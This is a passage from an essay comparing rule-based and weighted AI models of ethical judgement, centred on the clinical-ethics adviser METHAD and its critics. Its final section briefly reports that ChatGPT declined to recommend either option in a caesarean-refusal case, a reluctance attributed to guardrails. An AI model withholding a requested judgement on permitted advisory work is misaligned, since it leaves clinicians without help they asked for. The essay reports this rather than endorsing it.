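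In difficult comparisons, eight of the 20 participants based their decision on a single prominent feature, and four awarded points. One of these four gave one patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other patient two, for working hours and waiting time. When the researchers showed all the participants five possible strategies, most said that if-then rules and weighted features fitted their thinking best. Many preferred the weights, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

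Keswani and colleagues conclude that neither a simple weighted sum nor a rule-based model is sufficient. Thresholds and interactions violate the assumptions of the weighted sum, while a rule-based model might need "an infeasibly large number of rules" to handle every moral situation. This agrees with Meier and colleagues, but Keswani and colleagues base their argument on interviews and did not count the rules that any participant would need. The strategies they describe are mostly short. Much of the complexity comes from differences between people, which suggests that a separate rule for each person could be simpler than one rule for everyone.

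#### Testing the models on people's choices

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that compares patients in two stages. It first "edits" each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into a yes or no, and then adds up the results. The model allows for interactions because one feature can affect how another is edited.

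They trained a separate model for each person, using the choices of 55 participants in two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed known rules with some random variation. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives average accuracy. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability.

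| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Decision trees predicted real choices clearly less well than weighted sums, probably because people often add up several small advantages, which a tree has to reproduce branch by branch. The two-stage model predicted real choices no better than logistic regression in the first study and only one percentage point better in the second. The thresholds and interactions that people describe may therefore change few of their decisions, at least on the pairs in these studies.

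The two-stage model was more useful for explaining a person's choices. For one participant, it showed that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and that the first dependent counted far more than the second. It predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree. Its lead over logistic regression is small compared with the variation across repeated tests, but logistic regression did not reveal the interaction or the threshold.

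One of the artificial decision-makers gave a patient one point each for having dependents, for waiting more than six years and for gaining more years of life than the other patient. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds from 1,000 comparisons. Few ethicists will judge 1,000 cases, so these results are weak evidence about learning from a handful of examples.

#### Combining questions and sums

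Cousins and colleagues also prove what form such models can take. They assume that, except for a few features that set the context, the effect of changing two features together depends only on the effects of changing each one alone. This assumption and their basic assumptions about consistent choice imply that a model can combine a decision tree with weighted sums. The tree splits on the context features, and each leaf has its own weighted sum of the remaining features. The program may apply a threshold or another transformation to these features before adding them up.

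For the refusal dilemma, with harm and lost benefit each on a scale of 0, 1 or 2, such a rule could be:

```
Is the refusal fully autonomous?
  yes: accept
  no:  try again if 2 × harm + benefit ≥ 2, otherwise accept
```

This gives the right verdict in all 18 cases. If the relatives' agreement also mattered, the tree could first split on whether they were heirs, then give their agreement a positive or negative weight. A rule about 20 reasons could stay similarly short if only one or two of them changed the weights of the others. In their tests on real choices, Cousins and colleagues allowed just one context feature per person. A clinician could read the questions at the top of such a tree, but she would have to work through example cases to understand what the weights below them implied.

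## A weighted alternative tried in clinical ethics

Meier and colleagues built METHAD, an advisory program that uses weights throughout. They wanted it to need fewer examples than a deep neural network and be easier to inspect, but to handle unclear data and many interacting factors better than rules do. As a compromise, they used a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts joined by weighted causal links, with values between 0 and 1. METHAD's map has 21 concepts, called nodes, and 54 links.

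METHAD covers far more situations than MedEthEx. In one of its cases, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop the chemotherapy because of its strong side effects, although the treatment is highly effective and the child's prognosis is very promising. METHAD's output favours continuing, as the ethicists did. MedEthEx cannot represent this case because its only two actions are accepting a competent adult's refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind.

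### How the map reaches a recommendation

The user answers up to twenty questions about the patient and the treatment. Those on beneficence include how much the treatment could increase the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely that is. Those on nonmaleficence include how much it could reduce either, how likely that is, and whether the patient is willing to take the risk. A slider records whether the patient cares more about life expectancy or quality of life.

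For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-level scale, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, an advance directive should count for more the better it fits the decision. The opinion of a relative or other surrogate should count for more the better they know the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, only the expected benefits and harms should matter.

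The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of the link. An S-shaped function f then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

```
new value = f(sum of weight × value over all incoming links)
```

The program repeats this until the values stop changing. The output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

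A toy map with invented weights shows the process. A patient with full capacity refuses a highly beneficial treatment, so two inputs, the benefit and the competent refusal, stay fixed at 1. All the other nodes start at 0. The benefit feeds a node for beneficence, which feeds the output. The refusal feeds a node for autonomy, which feeds a node called "follow the refusal". That node counts against treatment, so its link to the output has a weight of −1. Every other weight is 1. The S-shaped function is f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6x)).

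| Update | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow the refusal | Output: treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The output jumps to 0.92 and then falls back to 0.05 because the benefit reaches it in two steps and the refusal takes three. In the toy map, at least, the spike is therefore not a sign of deliberation. Meier and colleagues publish a diagram of a similar case, in which an early spike reflects the enormous medical benefit before the recommendation settles against treatment.

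The S-shaped function also lets factors interact. Suppose capacity and a refusal each feed the same node with a weight of 0.4. With the function above, a refusal raises that node by 0.31 if the patient has no capacity and by 0.50 if the patient has full capacity. A plain weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases.

METHAD learns its weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights and repeatedly combines the sets whose results come closest to the ethicists' verdicts, occasionally making random changes. It stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

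### The cases and the test

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of verdicts. They rejected court judgments because these depend on factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because these cannot convey enough detail about each patient. They chose cases of the kind that go to clinical ethics committees, and took 69 from seven published collections rather than from their own hospital to reduce regional influence.

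They then added copies with only one value changed in each, so the learner can identify which factors matter in which circumstances. These copies resemble the fifth training case that would break the tie between harm and autonomy in the refusal dilemma.

The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, with the same mix of case types in both. They did this for three different splits. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment.

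| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
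| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The outputs differed from the ethicists' labels by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing. This average difference can diverge from accuracy. If the label is 0.6, an output of 0.45 is close but counts as wrong, and if the label is 1, an output of 0.55 counts as right despite being further off. In their technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) conclude that the map approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well".

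Agreement of 75% means the program matched about 52 of the 69 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points either way, and the figure for mental health is based on three patients. There is also no baseline for comparison. If most of the labels favoured treatment, a program that always recommended treatment would also have scored well above half.

The gap between training and testing is unsurprising, because each model had 54 weights and only about 46 original cases to learn them from. The altered copies helped, but they are not independent evidence. Meier and colleagues don't say whether a copy of a test case could end up in the training set. If it could, the 75% test result is too high. They think METHAD would need hundreds of new cases to become more robust, so a shortage of examples limits the map as well as rule learners.

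They argued against rules but did not test their argument by training a decision tree or ILP program on the 69 cases. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI) funded the work. IEAI's *METHAD* lists other learners that the project tested, but no rule learner. Those listed were forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards or infers the rewards from examples of behaviour. The comparison would take little work, since a tree could learn from the same splits and labels.

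### Competent refusals

METHAD made its worst early mistakes on treatment refusal, the subject MedEthEx handles best. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. If the label was 0.1, the output was between 0.4 and 0.7, and an output of 0.5 or more is a recommendation to treat the patient against his will. MedEthEx's errors would be milder, because the most it can recommend is another conversation with the patient.

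Meier explains that patients usually want treatments that promise large benefits at little risk. Autonomy and medical benefit therefore supported the same decision in the vast majority of the training cases, and very few cases showed what should happen when they conflict.

The toy map shows why cases where the patient consents teach a learner so little. Suppose the last link has a weight of −0.3 instead of −1. For a patient who consents, the output changes only from 0.91 to 0.93, so such cases barely distinguish the two maps. For a competent refusal, it changes from 0.05 to 0.74. If the training cases are mostly consenting patients, they contain almost no evidence favoring the map with the −1 weight, under which refusals are respected.

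Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy is the deciding factor. The published results probably date from after this change. If so, it worked, since refusals have the highest agreement in the table, at 92%. But that result would also be less independent than the others, because the team had already seen METHAD fail on this type of case and adjusted the training data to correct it.

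MedEthEx needed only the antibiotic case to learn to accept every fully autonomous refusal. In a weighted map, respect for a refusal has to outweigh the largest possible benefit, and the learner finds a large enough weight only if the training cases require one. A rule therefore seems better for a duty that should always prevail under some condition. METHAD's designers could have added such a rule by hand, testing for competent refusal before applying the map. The result would resemble the tree with weighted sums in its leaves.

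### What each system can explain

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its advisory system could ever recommend treating a competent adult against his will. For MedEthEx, the equivalent question is whether the system could ever challenge a fully autonomous refusal, and an auditor can answer it by checking four clauses in the system's principle. For METHAD, the auditor has to run the map on combinations of twenty answers, and there would be more than a million combinations even if each answer had only two possible values.

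When all the routes from any one medical answer to the output push in the same direction, the auditor needs to run the map only once. The auditor describes a competent refusal and sets every medical answer to the value that most favours treatment. If the output stays below 0.5, it will also stay below 0.5 for every other competent refusal of the same kind. This shortcut fails if some routes from the same answer push in opposite directions.

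METHAD is better than MedEthEx at showing that a decision was close, because MedEthEx gives only a verdict. A committee can see that a case with an output of 0.55 needs more scrutiny than one with an output of 0.97. But 0.55 could mean either that strong reasons on each side balance or that the case is unlike anything in the training set. On test cases the output was off by 0.23 on average, so small differences between outputs mean little.

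A reader can also inspect the values of the three principles and the weight of every link. Meier and colleagues suggest checking whether the strength and sign of each link match what ethicists would expect. This allows much more scrutiny than a deep network does. But many sets of 54 weights may fit the same cases about equally well, so an auditor should check whether all ten models for a split give a link the same sign before interpreting it. A weight also has no single explanation, unlike the cancer clause, because all the cases shape all the weights together.

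### Objections to METHAD

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published METHAD with many commentaries. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, are the most favourable about transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from. Even if METHAD is wrong, a committee that disagrees with it about how much beneficence should count has to work out why, and can then give the patient a clearer reason.

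Demaree-Cotton and colleagues expect less from the accuracy of a program that learns from ethics committees. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because its training data include scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. No such test can confirm an ethics committee's verdict, so a program trained on those verdicts can at best match the committees. They allow that pooling verdicts from many committees could average out the faults of any one committee, which would help most when a decision is urgent.

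They also find the training cases rather obvious. It is fairly clear that a doctor should operate on an unconscious adult if painful surgery will very probably save her life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. A trade-off that is right in the first case may not hold in the second, which is the kind of case where a committee would want advice. One remedy they propose is to train a program on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases, so that it could combine more factors than a person can keep in mind at once. But this relies on the assumption they had just questioned, that factors combine in hard cases as they do in easy ones.

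Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD has no neutral midpoint, which they think biases it towards intervention. The cut-off alone can hardly cause this bias, since it favours treatment only when the output is exactly 0.5. A stronger version of their objection is that METHAD has no range of outputs for which it refers the case to people. They also suspect that it gives outcomes too much influence, because beneficence and nonmaleficence both measure consequences. The early errors on competent refusals did favour treatment, but Meier's account of the training cases explains them without assuming that outcomes have too much influence.

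They also complain that many of the inputs are subjective, so the advice may change with the person who enters them. Physicians often disagree even when they tag cases on just four principles, so this is probably the most serious practical problem of the three, and switching from weights to rules would not solve it.

Coin and Dubljević would rather start from separate judgements of the agent, the deed and the consequences, and at first let a machine decide only when all three agree. This is cautious, but people least need help in those cases.

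METHAD leaves out justice, the fourth principle of biomedical ethics. Meier and colleagues explain that countries ration healthcare by different theories of fairness, and that they did not want to build one in. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reply that omitting justice makes a proposal unethical, because unequal access to care already affects the decisions METHAD would advise on. They want patients, families and communities to supply the judgements such a system learns from. They also warn of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first evidence one sees, which is another reason for a nurse to record her own view before seeing the system's advice.

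In their own field, they work on a system that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. It turns the conditions in donors' consent forms into standard machine-readable terms, so researchers can predict a refusal and know what to appeal against. Explicit terms work well there because somebody has already agreed to them, whereas in a bedside dilemma people disagree about the terms themselves.

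Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou doubt that anyone needed METHAD. They call it "a classic example of technical sweetness", a tool that its makers built without first considering what good or harm it could do. Benzinger and colleagues, however, reviewed 44 publications and found hopes that such tools would help small hospitals without an ethics service, as well as fears that clinicians would lose the sensitivity they gain from working through hard cases themselves. Only one of the publications was based on empirical research, so there is little evidence for either the hopes or the fears.

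Meier and colleagues answered their critics later in 2022 in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they separate criticism of how they developed METHAD from the question of whether hospitals should use such systems at all. In the original article, they had already ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future and suggested teaching and informal guidance instead. They imagined that machines might one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as emergencies with more moral decisions than people can handle, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject even that.

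### Language models as advisers

A doctor can describe a patient to a language model and get an answer, both in ordinary words, while METHAD's user has to fill in a questionnaire with up to twenty values and gets back one number. Meier points out in his 2026 comparison that this difference makes it hard to compare the two systems' performance in figures.

Meier discusses only one case, a 2023 test in which ChatGPT considered a woman who refuses a caesarean section. It went through each of the four principles and, in Meier's view, handled beneficence and justice well, but it repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. Meier notes that METHAD was also weak on refusals by competent patients, although the two systems have very different architectures. The shared weakness suggests a pattern, but one answer from one chatbot isn't enough to establish it.

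ChatGPT also declined to recommend either option. Meier attributes this kind of reluctance to guardrails, the limits that companies put on their chatbots' replies. The difference he stresses most is that METHAD gives a definite answer. That advantage has shrunk, since the language models in the VALUEPRISM tests did choose between two recommendations. Those tests did not measure whether the models' advice was good.

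Meier's deeper objection is that a chatbot predicts likely words, so moral reasons do not cause its answers. A similar objection applies to METHAD, because a genetic algorithm chose its weights for reproducing the ethicists' verdicts, not because anyone had argued for them. The main difference from a chatbot is that an ethicist can look up METHAD's weight for autonomy and object to it.

He would like a tool that gives both a precise verdict and a justification in words. Until one exists and is accurate enough, he would leave real decisions to people. A first step would be to give current language models METHAD's 69 cases in words and compare their verdicts with the same labels. The results should be interpreted carefully because the cases come from published casebooks, so a model may have seen the recommended answers in training.
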